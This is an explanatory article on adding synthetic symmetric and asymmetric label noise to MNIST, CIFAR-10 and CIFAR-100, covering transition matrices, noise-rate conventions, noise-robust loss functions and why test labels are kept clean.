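# Adding Synthetic Label Noise to Image Benchmarks: Symmetric and Asymmetric Corruption, and Why Test Labels Stay Clean

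## What is label noise, and why do researchers add it on purpose?

Label noise is the presence of wrong labels in a dataset. In an image dataset, a picture of a cat may be labelled "dog", though the picture itself is unchanged. Most large datasets contain some label noise, because people and automatic labelling procedures make mistakes. Researchers also add it on purpose to measure how well a classifier can learn despite it. They take a dataset whose labels they trust, replace a chosen share of the training labels with wrong ones, and train a classifier on the result. Much of this work uses three small benchmarks, MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and two types of noise. Symmetric noise spreads the wrong labels evenly over the other classes. Asymmetric noise gives images from chosen classes the label of a particular other class, usually a similar one.

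### Classifiers, losses and labels

An image classifier assigns an image to one of K classes. A neural network computes K probabilities that sum to 1 and predicts the class with the highest probability. Training adjusts the network's parameters to lower a loss, a number that measures how badly the output fits the label. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the network gives to the recorded label.

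Suppose a network is given a photograph of a cat and outputs probabilities of 0.90 for cat, 0.08 for dog and 0.02 for truck. If the recorded label is "cat", the cross-entropy loss is 0.11. If the label was wrongly recorded as "dog", the loss is 2.53, and the next training step moves the parameters towards predicting "dog" for this photograph, because the loss is computed from the recorded label whether or not it is correct.

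Researchers divide their images into a training set for fitting the model's parameters, a validation set for choosing settings such as when to stop training, and a test set reserved for the final measurement. Accuracy is the share of images for which the prediction matches the label. The goal is generalisation, the ability to classify images outside the training set correctly. High training accuracy does not guarantee generalisation, because a large network can also reach high accuracy on the training set by memorisation, which means fitting wrong labels one by one without a general rule that supports them.

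Each image has a true label, the class it belongs to, and an observed label, the one in the file. In their survey *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks*, Song, Kim and colleagues (2020) attribute mismatches between the two to cheap labelling by non-experts, labels taken from the text around web images, images that even experts find hard to label, and deliberate attacks. They cite estimates that between 8.0% and 38.5% of the labels in real-world datasets are wrong.

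### The transition matrix

The standard description of label noise is a K-by-K table called the transition matrix, T. Its entry T_ij is the probability that an image of true class i receives label j. Here is one for three classes:

| True class | Labelled "cat" | Labelled "dog" | Labelled "truck" |
|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0 |
| dog | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0 |
| truck | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.90 |

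Every row sums to 1. The diagonal holds the probabilities of a correct label, so the noise rate within class i is 1 − T_ii: 20% for cats, 30% for dogs and 10% for trucks. The overall rate η, the share of all labels that are wrong, is the average of these, weighted by how common each class is:

η = Σ_i p_i (1 − T_ii), where p_i is the share of images whose true class is i.

With equal numbers of cats, dogs and trucks, η is 20%. If 70% of the images were dogs, 20% cats and 10% trucks, the same matrix would give 26%. η is an expected value because each label is drawn at random, but on 50,000 images the actual share of changed labels will rarely differ from it by more than half a percentage point.

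Reading down a column shows how far to trust a given label. When the classes are balanced, only about 70% of the images labelled "cat" are cats (0.80 out of 0.80 + 0.30 + 0.05). Every image labelled "truck" is a truck, even though a tenth of the trucks are labelled as something else.

The matrix sets the probability of each label based only on the image's true class, so a sharp photograph of a cat and a blurred one have the same 0.20 chance of being labeled "dog". This is called class-conditional noise, and it includes both symmetric and asymmetric noise. Real mistakes often depend on the individual image too (instance-dependent noise), which a single matrix can't represent.

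Under this assumption, the probability of observing label j for an image is Σ_i T_ij × (probability that the true class is i). If a picture has a 0.9 probability of being a cat and a 0.1 probability of being a dog, the matrix above implies an observed "cat" with probability 0.9 × 0.80 + 0.1 × 0.30 = 0.75, and an observed "dog" with probability 0.25. Several methods for training on noisy data run this calculation inside the network, so that its output fits the noisy labels while the layer beneath estimates the true ones.

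Notation differs from paper to paper. Song and colleagues, for example, write τ for the noise rate and use η for the learning rate, the size of each training step.

### What injection offers

In a dataset with natural noise, experimenters don't know which labels are wrong, or even how many. Sukhbaatar, Bruna and colleagues (2014) used both natural and synthetic noise in *Training Convolutional Networks with Noisy Labels*. For a collection of 0.9 million images from web search engines, they had to browse some of the pictures and assume that 20% belonged to none of the classes. For their controlled experiments, they set the transition matrix themselves, so they knew the noise rate.

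One of those experiments used ImageNet, which has 1.2 million training images in 1,000 classes. The researchers flipped half the training labels, spreading each class's wrong labels over ten other classes picked at random. A standard network's error rose from 39.8% to 53.7%. When they added a final layer that estimates the transition matrix during training, the error fell to 45.2%. With the true matrix fixed in that layer, it fell to 41.4%. A standard network trained only on the correctly labelled half had an error of 48.5%.

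Researchers can make all of these comparisons only if they inject the noise themselves. The images, the network and the size of the training set stayed the same while the labels changed, so the rise of 13.9 points is the effect of the noise. Because the experimenters knew the matrix, they could measure the loss from having to estimate it, which was 3.8 points. They also knew which labels they had flipped, so they could test the obvious remedy of discarding those images. Discarding them recovered 5.2 points, while keeping the bad labels and modelling the noise recovered 8.5.

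Researchers use this control in three main ways. The most common is to compare noise-robust training methods, of which Song and colleagues review 62. Some change the network's architecture, as in the ImageNet experiment. Others limit overfitting, replace the loss function, adjust the loss of individual examples, or try to pick out the correctly labelled examples and train on those. By injecting noise, researchers can test all of these methods on the same errors at the same rate.

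Second, researchers add label noise to study memorisation. Song and colleagues report that Zhang and colleagues showed deep networks can fit an entire training set, whatever share of its labels is corrupted. Randomly assigned labels are useful for this research because nothing in the image predicts them, so a network that reproduces one has almost certainly memorised that individual example. An experimenter who knows which labels are random can therefore track memorisation as it happens.

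Researchers also inject label noise to test tools that search datasets for wrong labels. *AQuA* (2023) is a benchmarking tool for this kind of label quality assessment. Because researchers know which labels they flipped, they can measure what share of these errors a tool found and what share of its alarms were correct. But if a tool correctly flags a mistake in the original labels, that flag is counted as a false alarm.

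### Where the practice came from

Researchers were corrupting data on purpose before deep learning. In *Induction of Decision Trees* (1986), Quinlan studied programs that learn to classify objects through a sequence of questions about their attributes. One task had 551 objects, derived from chess positions, with 39 two-valued attributes and two classes. Quinlan corrupted a single attribute, all the attributes, or the class labels, at levels from 5% to 100%. At a noise level of n%, each affected value had an n% chance of being replaced by a random one, which could match the original. Quinlan explained in a footnote that always switching a two-valued attribute to its other value would have inverted the attribute without losing any information. Error grew roughly in line with the corruption of the class labels, from 2.6% at the 5% level to 21.8% at 50% and 49.6% at 100%, about the same as guessing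 between the two classes.

Quinlan had no separate test set. He built each tree from all 551 corrupted objects, then used it to classify the same objects "corrupted anew". It is unclear from this wording whether the class labels used for scoring were also corrupted, but the reported error rate suggests they were not. At the 90% noise level, about 45% of corrupted labels would be wrong. Because those errors are random, no tree could be expected to have an error rate much below 45% when scored against such labels, yet Quinlan reports 34.1%.

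Two years later, Angluin and Laird (1988) developed a theory of the idea in *Learning From Noisy Examples*, without using a dataset. In their model, known as random classification noise, each example is left unchanged, but its yes-or-no label is flipped independently with probability η. The model requires η to be below one half, because at one half the labels carry no information. The learner succeeds if its rule is close to the true rule, regardless of how well it fits the noisy labels.

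Their central argument takes two lines. Let a candidate rule be wrong on a share d of examples. It disagrees with the noisy label either when the rule is wrong and the label is right, or when the rule is right and the label is wrong:

disagreement = d(1 − η) + (1 − d)η = η + d(1 − 2η).

The true rule has d = 0, so it disagrees with the noisy labels at rate η, and any other rule disagrees more often. At η = 0.2, a rule that is wrong on 10% of examples disagrees with 26% of the noisy labels, against 20% for the true rule. With enough examples, a learner can therefore find a good rule by choosing the one that disagrees with the fewest noisy labels. The gap shrinks as η approaches one half, so the learner needs more examples. Kearns (1998), in *Efficient Noise-Tolerant Learning From Statistical Queries*, credits Angluin and Laird with formalising the simplest kind of label noise and notes that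 the model had by then also become common in experimental work.

A single η treats both classes alike. In 2013 Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues, in *Learning with Noisy Labels*, let the two classes have different flip rates, which is class-conditional noise with K = 2. They showed how to correct a loss function when the rates are known. If both are 0.2, one replaces the loss on the observed label by

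(0.8 × loss on the observed label − 0.2 × loss on the other label) / 0.6.

Averaged over the random flips, this equals the ordinary loss on the true label, so minimising it on noisy data has the same goal as training on clean data. They flipped training labels in artificial data and in small benchmark tables of medical and other records, at paired rates of 0.2 and 0.2, 0.3 and 0.1, or 0.4 and 0.4. They measured accuracy "with respect to the clean distribution", meaning against uncorrupted test labels, but tuned their methods on noisy labels. On one artificial two-dimensional problem, a standard method, the support vector machine, scored 90.8% without noise and 88.5% with 40% of the labels flipped.

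The practice reached deep image classifiers in 2014, when Sukhbaatar and colleagues corrupted the training labels of ImageNet, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a set of house-number digits from street photographs. They state that they left the test labels unchanged. On SVHN, an ordinary network tolerated up to about 30% noise, and a network with the extra layer tolerated up to about 70%. Sukhbaatar and colleagues cite earlier neural networks that modeled label noise, by Larsen and colleagues in 1998, who assumed symmetric noise, and by Mnih and Hinton in 2012, who had only two classes. The 2014 work contributed a full matrix for many classes, transposed relative to T, with the true class along the columns.

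Reed, Lee and colleagues (2014), in *Training Deep Neural Networks on Noisy Labels with Bootstrapping*, added label noise to MNIST. They fixed one random permutation of the ten digits and applied it to each training label with a probability they varied, so all the wrong labels for a given digit were the same. To counter the noise, they trained the network on a blend of the recorded label and its own current prediction. They describe corrupting only training examples and do not discuss the test labels. Their method has the problem described in Quinlan's footnote. Once the permutation is applied to more than half of a digit's examples, the wrong label is more common than the right one, and at 100% the permutation only renames the digits.

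### The three datasets

MNIST consists of handwritten digits, each scaled and centred in a small greyscale image. LeCun, Cortes and Burges recommend it in *The MNIST Database* for trying out methods with little preparation. The two CIFAR sets contain colour photographs of 32 by 32 pixels, taken from a larger web collection called 80 Million Tiny Images. Krizhevsky gives their composition in *The CIFAR-10 dataset*.

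| Dataset | Classes | Training images | Test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 10 digits | 60,000 | 10,000 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 50,000 (5,000 per class) | 10,000 (1,000 per class) |
| CIFAR-100 | 100, in 20 superclasses | 50,000 (500 per class) | 10,000 (100 per class) |

None of the three datasets comes with a validation set, so researchers who want one usually set aside part of the training images. The classes of CIFAR-10 are airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. The CIFAR classes are equal in size, so η for these datasets is the plain average of the class noise rates.

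Each CIFAR-100 image has a fine label for its class and a coarse label for its superclass, a group of five classes such as "large carnivores" (bear, leopard, lion, tiger and wolf). Superclasses are a convenient source of similar classes for asymmetric noise, but they are based on theme as much as appearance. "Household electrical devices", for example, includes clocks, computer keyboards and lamps.

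## How is symmetric noise added, and what does it assume?

Adding symmetric noise takes only a few lines of code, but small differences in those lines change how many labels end up wrong.

### The procedure

For an experiment on CIFAR-10 with 40% noise, the steps are:

1. Set aside any validation images before corrupting anything. The 10,000 test images stay out of the process altogether.
2. Fix the seed of the random number generator, so that others can reproduce the same wrong labels.
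3. Choose which training labels to corrupt.
4. For each chosen label, draw a replacement at random, giving every candidate class the same probability.
5. Save the new labels and use the saved copy throughout training.

In *Learning to Learn from Noisy Labeled Data*, Li, Wong and colleagues (2018) first set aside 10% of the CIFAR-10 training images for validation, then corrupted labels only among the remaining 45,000. This doesn't change the number of images, unlike experiments that add extra randomly labelled images to a dataset.

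Saving the labels matters because real labelling errors stay the same throughout training. If the program instead drew new labels for every epoch (one pass through the training set), then over 120 epochs at 40% noise, a cat photograph would be labelled "cat" about 72 times and given each of the nine other labels about five times. The errors would largely cancel out, and the network would have no fixed wrong label to memorise.

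Step 3 can be done in two ways. The program can corrupt each image's label independently with probability 0.4, as Ghosh, Kumar and Sastry (2017) did in *Robust Loss Functions under Label Noise for Deep Neural Networks*. Or it can corrupt the labels of exactly 40% of the images. *Symmetric Cross Entropy for Robust Learning with Noisy Labels* (2019) describes flipping the labels of "a given proportion of training samples", which suggests an exact count.

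Over a whole CIFAR training set, the choice hardly matters because the realised rate stays close to the expected one. The rate varies more within a single class. A CIFAR-100 class has 500 training images, so its noise rate has a standard deviation of 2.2 points, and a few of the 100 classes will probably fall below 36% or rise above 44%. Picking exactly 40% of the whole training set does not prevent this, because the chosen images still fall unevenly across classes. Every class gets the same rate only if the program picks 40% within each one.

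Researchers usually repeat the experiment with several seeds and report the average. Ghosh and colleagues averaged six runs, and *Mitigating Label Noise through Data Ambiguation* (Lienen and Hüllermeier, 2023) averaged five. The 2023 results show why one run may not be enough. With a quarter of the CIFAR-10 labels redrawn, the paper's method averaged 91.5% accuracy with a standard deviation of 0.2 points. With three quarters redrawn, it averaged 48.1% with a standard deviation of 15.4 points.

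### The exclusive and inclusive conventions

Step 4 does not specify which classes the new label can come from. Under the exclusive convention, the program draws from the K − 1 wrong classes, so every chosen label ends up wrong. Under the inclusive convention, it draws from all K classes, so on average one in K of the chosen labels stays unchanged. Kim, Yim and colleagues (2019) call these "symm-exc" and "symm-inc" in *NLNL*.

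Let p be the probability that the program redraws a label under the inclusive convention, while η remains the share of wrong labels. The transition matrix then has these entries:

| | Exclusive | Inclusive |
|---|---|---|
| Correct label, T_ii | 1 − η | 1 − p + p/K |
| Each wrong label, T_ij | η/(K − 1) | p/K |

A redrawn label is wrong with probability (K − 1)/K, so the conversion is

η = p(K − 1)/K.

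Both conventions produce the same family of matrices. They differ in which number the researcher reports as the noise rate. For ten classes, the same nominal rate gives:

| Nominal rate | Wrong labels, exclusive | Wrong labels, inclusive | True label against each wrong one, exclusive | True label against each wrong one, inclusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 18% | 0.80 / 0.022 | 0.82 / 0.02 |
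| 50% | 50% | 45% | 0.50 / 0.056 | 0.55 / 0.05 |
| 80% | 80% | 72% | 0.20 / 0.089 | 0.28 / 0.08 |
| 90% | 90% | 81% | 0.10 / 0.100 | 0.19 / 0.09 |

The last row shows the largest difference. At an exclusive rate of 90%, an image of a cat is equally likely to receive any of the ten labels, so the label carries no information about the class. At an inclusive rate of 90%, the true label is still about twice as likely as any other. The gap shrinks as the number of classes grows. An inclusive rate of 50% makes 25% of labels wrong with two classes and 49.5% with 100. The convention therefore matters on MNIST and CIFAR-10 but makes very little difference on CIFAR-100.

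Papers differ on whether the replacement label can be the original, correct one. Ghosh and colleagues define symmetric noise as exclusive, meaning that it cannot, as do *Symmetric Cross Entropy for Robust Learning with Noisy Labels* and *KNN-enhanced Deep Learning Against Noisy Labels* (Kong, Li and colleagues, 2020). In text classification, *Weed Out, Then Harvest* (Yuan, Chen and Zhang, 2025) also replaces labels with "one of the other classes", at rates of 20% and 40%. Lienen and Hüllermeier use the inclusive definition, stating that the correct label can be chosen again, and *Reliable Label Correction is a Good Booster* (2022) writes out the inclusive probabilities. Quinlan's 1986 noise was also inclusive. Li and colleagues replaced labels with "a random one-hot vector", meaning a random class, which reads as inclusive but is not explicit.

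*Which Strategies Matter for Noisy Label Classification?* (2020) pointed out that earlier papers used two definitions of symmetric noise, and the survey *Noisy Label Processing for Classification* (2024) still lists both. The formulas are easy to mix up. *A Survey on Deep Learning with Noisy Labels* (Cordeiro and Carneiro, 2020) describes both versions correctly in words but prints η/(K − 1) as the flip probability for each, when the inclusive version should have K in the denominator.

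Kim and colleagues had to use both conventions to compare their method with four earlier papers, because three used exclusive noise and one used inclusive noise. In the inclusive comparison, an ordinary network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 72.2% at a nominal 30% noise to 55.3% at a nominal 50%. The share of wrong labels rose from 27% to 45%, so the network lost almost one point of accuracy for each extra point of wrong labels. At that rate, mistaking an inclusive 50% for an exclusive 50% would make a difference of nearly five points. The mistake would matter less for noise-robust methods, which lose accuracy more slowly, but the margins between those methods are often small. In the same comparison, for example, Kim and colleagues beat the best earlier method by 1.7 points at a nominal 50%.

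The convention also affects how one judges a tool that searches for wrong labels. At a nominal noise rate of 50%, only 45% of the training labels were wrong. The filter built by Kim and colleagues flagged 45.15% of the training labels and caught 95.8% of the wrong ones. Anyone comparing the flagged share with the nominal rate would wrongly conclude that the filter had missed about a tenth of the errors.

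### The assumptions

Symmetric noise makes all errors equally likely, so once the number of classes is fixed, the matrix has a single parameter, η. At η = 0.4 on CIFAR-10, a truck is as likely as a cat to be mislabeled. A cat has a 4.4% chance of being labeled "dog" and the same chance of being labeled "truck", even though people rarely confuse cats with trucks. As with all class-conditional noise, the chance of each error depends only on the image's true class. Errors are also independent of one another, whereas a careless annotator might get a whole batch wrong.

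Cordeiro and Carneiro consider symmetric noise unlikely to represent a realistic scenario, but note that it is the main baseline in the field. *Noisy Label Processing for Classification* says it is still used because the model is simple and the noise is easy to generate.

Symmetric noise is easier to analyse when the classes are equal in size, as in the CIFAR datasets. The expected number of labels per class then stays the same, and every label is correct with probability 1 − η, whichever class it names. Neither property holds when class sizes differ. Suppose trucks make up 1% of a ten-class dataset and η is 0.4. Correctly labelled trucks are then 0.6% of all images, while other objects labelled "truck" are 4.4%. Only 12% of the images labelled "truck" are trucks, although 60% of the trucks have the right label.

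### When the true label stops being the most common

A noise rate above 50% sounds as if it should make learning impossible, since most labels are wrong. With more than two classes it does not, because the wrong labels are divided among several classes. The true label remains the most common one as long as its probability exceeds that of each wrong label:

1 − η > η/(K − 1), which rearranges to η < (K − 1)/K.

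The threshold is 50% for two classes (the limit in Angluin and Laird's model), 90% for ten and 99% for 100. For example, the CIFAR-10 training set has 5,000 cat images. At η = 0.8, about 1,000 of them keep the label "cat" and about 444 get each of the nine other labels. "Cat" is still more than twice as common as any other label, even though 80% of the labels are wrong.

Under the inclusive convention, the threshold corresponds to p = 1, when the program redraws every label. An exclusive program can exceed the threshold. At η = 0.95 with ten classes, for example, the true label has a probability of 0.05 and each wrong label has a probability of 0.106. The labels carry some information again, but the least common label is the best guess, so a model trained in the ordinary way would learn to avoid the right answer.

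The same threshold applies to images whose class is uncertain. Priebe, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise*, relate the probability q_k of observing label k for an image to the probability p_k that its true class is k:

q_k = η/(K − 1) + (1 − ηK/(K − 1)) p_k.

Suppose a blurred photograph shows a dog with probability 0.6 and a cat with probability 0.4, in a ten-class dataset with η = 0.45. The formula gives 0.05 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.35 for the label "dog", 0.25 for "cat" and 0.05 for each other class. The noise brings the probabilities closer together without changing their order. Below the threshold, the multiplier of p_k is positive, so the most probable observed label is also the most probable true class. A classifier that learned the noisy probabilities exactly would make the best possible predictions of the true class without any correction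 for noise.

### Losses that satisfy the symmetry condition

Ghosh and colleagues reached a related result by asking instead which loss functions have the same best classifier with and without symmetric noise.

Let L(f(x), j) be the loss of a network f on an image x when the recorded label is j. The loss function is symmetric if these losses, summed over all K possible labels, equal the same constant C for every image and every network. This use of "symmetric" is unrelated to symmetric noise. Despite its name, the loss in *Symmetric Cross Entropy for Robust Learning with Noisy Labels* does not meet this condition, because one of its two parts is ordinary cross-entropy.

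The risk R(f) is the average loss over all the images the classifier could encounter, scored against their true labels. R_η(f) is the same average scored against noisy labels. Take an image with true class y. Averaged over the random flip, its loss is

(1 − η) L(f(x), y) + η/(K − 1) × (the sum of the losses for the K − 1 wrong labels).

For a symmetric loss, the sum in brackets is C − L(f(x), y). Substituting this and averaging over all images gives

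R_η(f) = ηC/(K − 1) + (1 − ηK/(K − 1)) R(f).

The noisy risk is thus a constant plus a multiple of the clean risk. The constant is the same for every network, and the multiplier is positive whenever η is below (K − 1)/K. In that range, a network with a lower clean risk than another also has a lower noisy risk, so the same network minimises both. When η equals (K − 1)/K, the multiplier is zero and all networks have the same noisy risk.

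Angluin and Laird's formula, η + d(1 − 2η), is the two-class case, with a loss of 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one. (For K classes, the same loss connects clean and noisy test accuracy, which matters for the choice of test labels.)

A network cannot easily train on that loss, because small changes in its parameters usually don't change its predictions. Mean absolute error is a smoother alternative that also satisfies the condition. It adds up the absolute differences between the network's K outputs and the ideal output, which is 1 for the recorded class and 0 for the others. If the network gives the recorded class probability u, the loss is 2 − 2u. Because the K probabilities sum to 1, the losses for all K labels always add up to 2K − 2.

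Cross-entropy fails the test. Compare the earlier output of 0.90 for cat, 0.08 for dog and 0.02 for truck with an output that gives each class one third:

| Loss and output | If labelled "cat" | If labelled "dog" | If labelled "truck" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute error, confident output | 0.20 | 1.84 | 1.96 | 4.00 |
| Mean absolute error, even output | 1.33 | 1.33 | 1.33 | 4.00 |
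| Cross-entropy, confident output | 0.105 | 2.526 | 3.912 | 6.543 |
| Cross-entropy, even output | 1.099 | 1.099 | 1.099 | 3.296 |

Symmetric noise amounts to giving a share p of the images a label drawn evenly from all K classes, so it adds p/K times the loss summed over all K labels to the risk. Under cross-entropy, this sum is smaller when the network assigns every class equal probability, so the noise pushes the network towards less confident predictions. Under mean absolute error, the sum is constant, so the noise has no such effect. Mean squared error is an intermediate case because its sum varies only between K − 1 and 2K − 2, whereas the cross-entropy sum has no upper limit.

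Ghosh and colleagues also relaxed the assumption that every image is equally likely to be mislabelled. If the noise rate varies between images but the wrong labels are still spread evenly, a symmetric loss keeps its guarantee provided that some network has a clean risk of zero and every image's noise rate is below the threshold. If the lowest clean risk is ρ > 0, the network with the lowest noisy risk may not have the lowest clean risk, but its clean risk is at most ρ/(1 − Kη_max/(K − 1)), where η_max is the highest noise rate of any image.

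The symmetry condition is sufficient for robustness but not necessary. Given unlimited data and a flexible enough network, minimising cross-entropy recovers the noisy label probabilities, and Priebe and colleagues show that these rank the classes correctly. A symmetric loss gives a stronger guarantee, because the network that minimises it is the same with or without the noise, even when no available network can represent those probabilities.

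### Why a network can still memorise the noise

These guarantees describe averages over unlimited data, while a real training set has a fixed number of images, each with one stored label. With ten classes and η = 0.45, a network that assigns probability 1 to the true class of every training image has a mean absolute error of 0 on the correctly labelled images and 2 on the rest, an average of 0.9. A network that has memorised every stored label has an average of 0, so it does better on the training set even though the loss is symmetric. Its advantage would disappear only on new images with newly drawn noisy labels, because memorising the old labels doesn't help it predict new random flips.

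For finite training sets, Ghosh and colleagues prove that the extra error from having limited data is at most ε/(1 − ηK/(K − 1)). Here ε shrinks as the number of examples grows relative to the VC dimension, the largest number of examples that a type of classifier can fit under every possible labelling. With ten classes, the bound is 2ε at η = 0.45 and 9ε at η = 0.8. But a deep network that can fit any labelling of its training set has a VC dimension at least as large as that set, so ε is not small and the bound is too loose to be useful.

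Their own experiments are consistent with this limit. They trained on noisy labels and tested on clean ones:

| Dataset and loss | No noise | 30% noise | 60% noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, cross-entropy | 99.4% | 91.4% | 58.9% |
| MNIST, mean absolute error | 99.2% | 98.9% | 98.0% |
| CIFAR-10, cross-entropy | 78.1% | 56.0% | 30.8% |
| CIFAR-10, mean absolute error | 78.1% | 70.1% | 53.3% |

On MNIST, mean absolute error comes close to the theoretical ideal. On CIFAR-10, it does much better than cross-entropy but still loses 25 points at 60% noise, well below the 90% threshold. Priebe and colleagues, by contrast, found that convolutional networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10 without noise correction lost accuracy very slowly until the noise approached 90%. Both groups used exclusive symmetric noise, so the difference must come from how they built and trained their networks.

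Much of the practical advantage of mean absolute error comes from how it weights examples during training. If the network gives the recorded class a probability of u, cross-entropy pushes up that class's score, the raw number the network converts into a probability, with a strength of 1 − u, while mean absolute error does so with a strength of 2u(1 − u). If a cat is mislabelled "truck" and the network gives "truck" a probability of 0.02, the two strengths are 0.98 and 0.04. The mislabelled example therefore has little effect on training under mean absolute error, which slows memorisation.

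Mean absolute error also nearly ignores correctly labelled images that the network has not learned yet. At the start of training on CIFAR-100, the network gives every class a probability of about 0.01, so the gradients from all images are small. Zhang and Sabuncu (2018), in *Generalized Cross Entropy Loss for Training Deep Neural Networks with Noisy Labels*, showed that mean absolute error can perform poorly with deep networks and large datasets, and proposed a family of losses between mean absolute error and cross-entropy.

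Losses in between are generally not symmetric. In *Symmetrization of Loss Functions for Robust Training of Neural Networks*, Lemire Paquin, Chaib-Draa and Giguère (2026) make any loss symmetric by subtracting, for each output, the average of the losses over all K labels, so that the new losses sum to zero. Applied to cross-entropy, this gives the multi-class unhinged loss, which is the average of the K scores minus the score of the recorded class. Its gradient does not shrink when the recorded class has a low probability. Because the loss has no lower limit, they rescale the scores to a fixed length. They also combine it with mean absolute error in a loss called α-MAE, where α sets the balance.

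All three of these losses are symmetric, so they have the same guarantee, but their clean test accuracy differs greatly:

| Loss | CIFAR-10, no noise | CIFAR-10, 40% | CIFAR-10, 80% | CIFAR-100, no noise | CIFAR-100, 40% | CIFAR-100, 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy (not symmetric) | 93.45 | 69.69 | 32.59 | 77.25 | 47.75 | 14.74 |
| Mean absolute error | 88.80 | 84.33 | 47.86 | 16.74 | 7.29 | 2.42 |
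| Unhinged | 93.03 | 86.21 | 50.47 | 74.65 | 59.90 | 20.97 |
| α-MAE | 92.64 | 88.17 | 62.08 | 73.96 | 65.90 | 29.89 |

A network trained with mean absolute error reaches only 16.74% accuracy on CIFAR-100 without added noise. Memorising wrong labels cannot be the cause, because the network fails to fit even the correct ones. α-MAE largely solves this problem, but it still loses 44 percentage points of accuracy on CIFAR-100 at 80% noise, which is below the 99% threshold for that dataset.

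Some of the remaining drop in accuracy depends on the learning rate schedule. For the results in the table, Lemire Paquin and colleagues lowered the learning rate gradually. When they instead kept it constant for the first 95% of training and then divided it by ten, accuracy with the unhinged loss rose from 20.97% to 37.11% on CIFAR-100 at 80% noise.

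## How is asymmetric noise added, and what does it assume?

The standard method for adding asymmetric noise comes from *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise* (Patrini, Rozza and colleagues, 2016). It relabels images from chosen classes as a similar class.

### The class maps

Patrini and colleagues chose these changes:

| Dataset | Changes of label |
|---|---|
| MNIST | 2 → 7, 3 → 8, 5 ↔ 6, 7 → 1 |
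| CIFAR-10 | truck → automobile, bird → airplane, deer → horse, cat ↔ dog |
| CIFAR-100 | each class → the next class in its superclass, and the last → the first |

An image from an affected class receives the new label with probability r and keeps its own with probability 1 − r. Some changes go in only one direction, so trucks can be relabeled "automobile" but automobiles always keep their label. Cats and dogs can each receive the other's label. In CIFAR-100's aquatic mammals superclass, the changes form a circle, from beaver to dolphin, dolphin to otter, otter to seal, seal to whale, and whale to beaver.

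The program should look up each image's class in an untouched copy of the labels. If it instead edits a single list, changing 40% of the "cat" labels to "dog" and then 40% of the "dog" labels to "cat", the second step changes some of the cats' labels back, and only 24% of the cats end up mislabelled. On MNIST, the same mistake could relabel some 2s as 7s and then as 1s.

### Why these pairs?

Patrini and colleagues give one reason for their choice, to "mimic some of the structure of real mistakes for similar classes", with cat and dog as the example. They cite no counts of human errors or measure of similarity between classes.

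They do defend class-conditional noise in general as a useful approximation when non-experts cannot tell two classes apart whichever image they see, as with dog breeds, bird species or narrow categories of clothing. That argument applies better to seals and otters than to birds and airplanes. Almost anyone can tell a bird from an airplane in a clear photograph, so a mistake is likely only when the picture is small or blurred, and then it depends on the image as well as the class. The argument also doesn't explain why trucks should be mislabeled as automobiles but never the reverse. On CIFAR-100, the superclasses determine the pairs, and if the classes within each superclass are in alphabetical order, some computer keyboards are labeled "lamp".

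Some later papers take the resemblance for granted. *SemiNLL* (2020), for example, describes asymmetric noise as similar to real-world noise because it flips labels to similar classes. Researchers needed human labels for the same images before they could check whether people really confuse these classes.

### Pair flipping, and other meanings of "asymmetric"

Pair flipping changes each label to the next class in the list with probability r, and the last class wraps around to the first. The CIFAR-10 list is alphabetical, so some cats are relabelled "deer", some frogs "horse" and some ships "truck". Any resemblance between neighbouring classes is a coincidence, so there is no reason to expect these errors to match human mistakes. Pair flipping is still a hard test because it concentrates the errors of each class on one wrong label.

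Some papers call both schemes asymmetric. *Selective Posterior Margin Regularization for Forward-Corrected Classification* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), for example, distinguishes "semantic" asymmetric noise from a "cyclic" version. Patrini and colleagues use "asymmetric" for any class-conditional noise. In their two-class experiment on film reviews, they fixed the flip rate at 5% in one direction and varied it in the other.

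*Asymmetric Loss Functions for Learning with Noisy Labels* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2021) defines asymmetric noise more narrowly, requiring every image to have the same overall chance of a wrong label and one wrong label to be more likely than the others. Taken literally, this excludes the standard CIFAR-10 map, because automobiles have no chance of a wrong label under that map. "40% asymmetric noise" is therefore an incomplete description without the class map.

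### How many labels end up wrong?

The nominal rate in asymmetric noise is usually r, the flip probability within an affected class. The share of all labels that are wrong is

η = r × (the share of images that belong to affected classes).

| Scheme | Affected classes | r | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 map | 5 of 10 | 40% | 20%, or 10,000 images |
| MNIST map | 5 of 10 | 40% | about 20% |
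| CIFAR-100 map | 100 of 100 | 40% | 40%, or 20,000 images |
| Pair flipping on CIFAR-10 | 10 of 10 | 45% | 45%, or 22,500 images |

The same nominal 40% thus produces twice as many wrong labels on CIFAR-100 as on CIFAR-10. Comparing asymmetric with symmetric noise at the same nominal rate is also misleading on CIFAR-10. At a nominal 20%, a 14-layer network that Patrini and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 with ordinary cross-entropy scored 83.7% under symmetric noise and 85.0% under asymmetric noise. The asymmetric noise had corrupted only half as many labels, so the slightly higher score doesn't show that it is milder. On CIFAR-100 both kinds corrupted 20% of labels, so the scores of 57.9% under symmetric noise and 63.5% under asymmetric noise can be compared fairly.

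The CIFAR-10 map also changes how many images carry each label. With r at 40%, the training set looks like this:

| Label | Images with this label | Share correct |
|---|---|---|
| airplane, automobile, horse | 7,000 each | 71% |
| bird, deer, truck | 3,000 each | 100% |
| cat, dog | 5,000 each | 60% |
| frog, ship | 5,000 each | 100% |

Half of the ten labels are completely reliable. A method that discards the same share of images from every class would throw away correct "truck" labels and keep wrong "cat" labels. *Manifold DivideMix* (2023) notes that this unevenness makes it harder to select correctly labelled examples. On CIFAR-100, and under pair flipping on CIFAR-10, each class gains about as many images as it loses, so the labels stay balanced and equally unreliable.

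### Why r stays below 50%

An image that is certainly a truck receives the label "truck" with probability 1 − r and "automobile" with probability r. The true label is more common than the wrong one only if r is below 50%. With symmetric noise on ten classes, the true label is the most common as long as r is below 90%.

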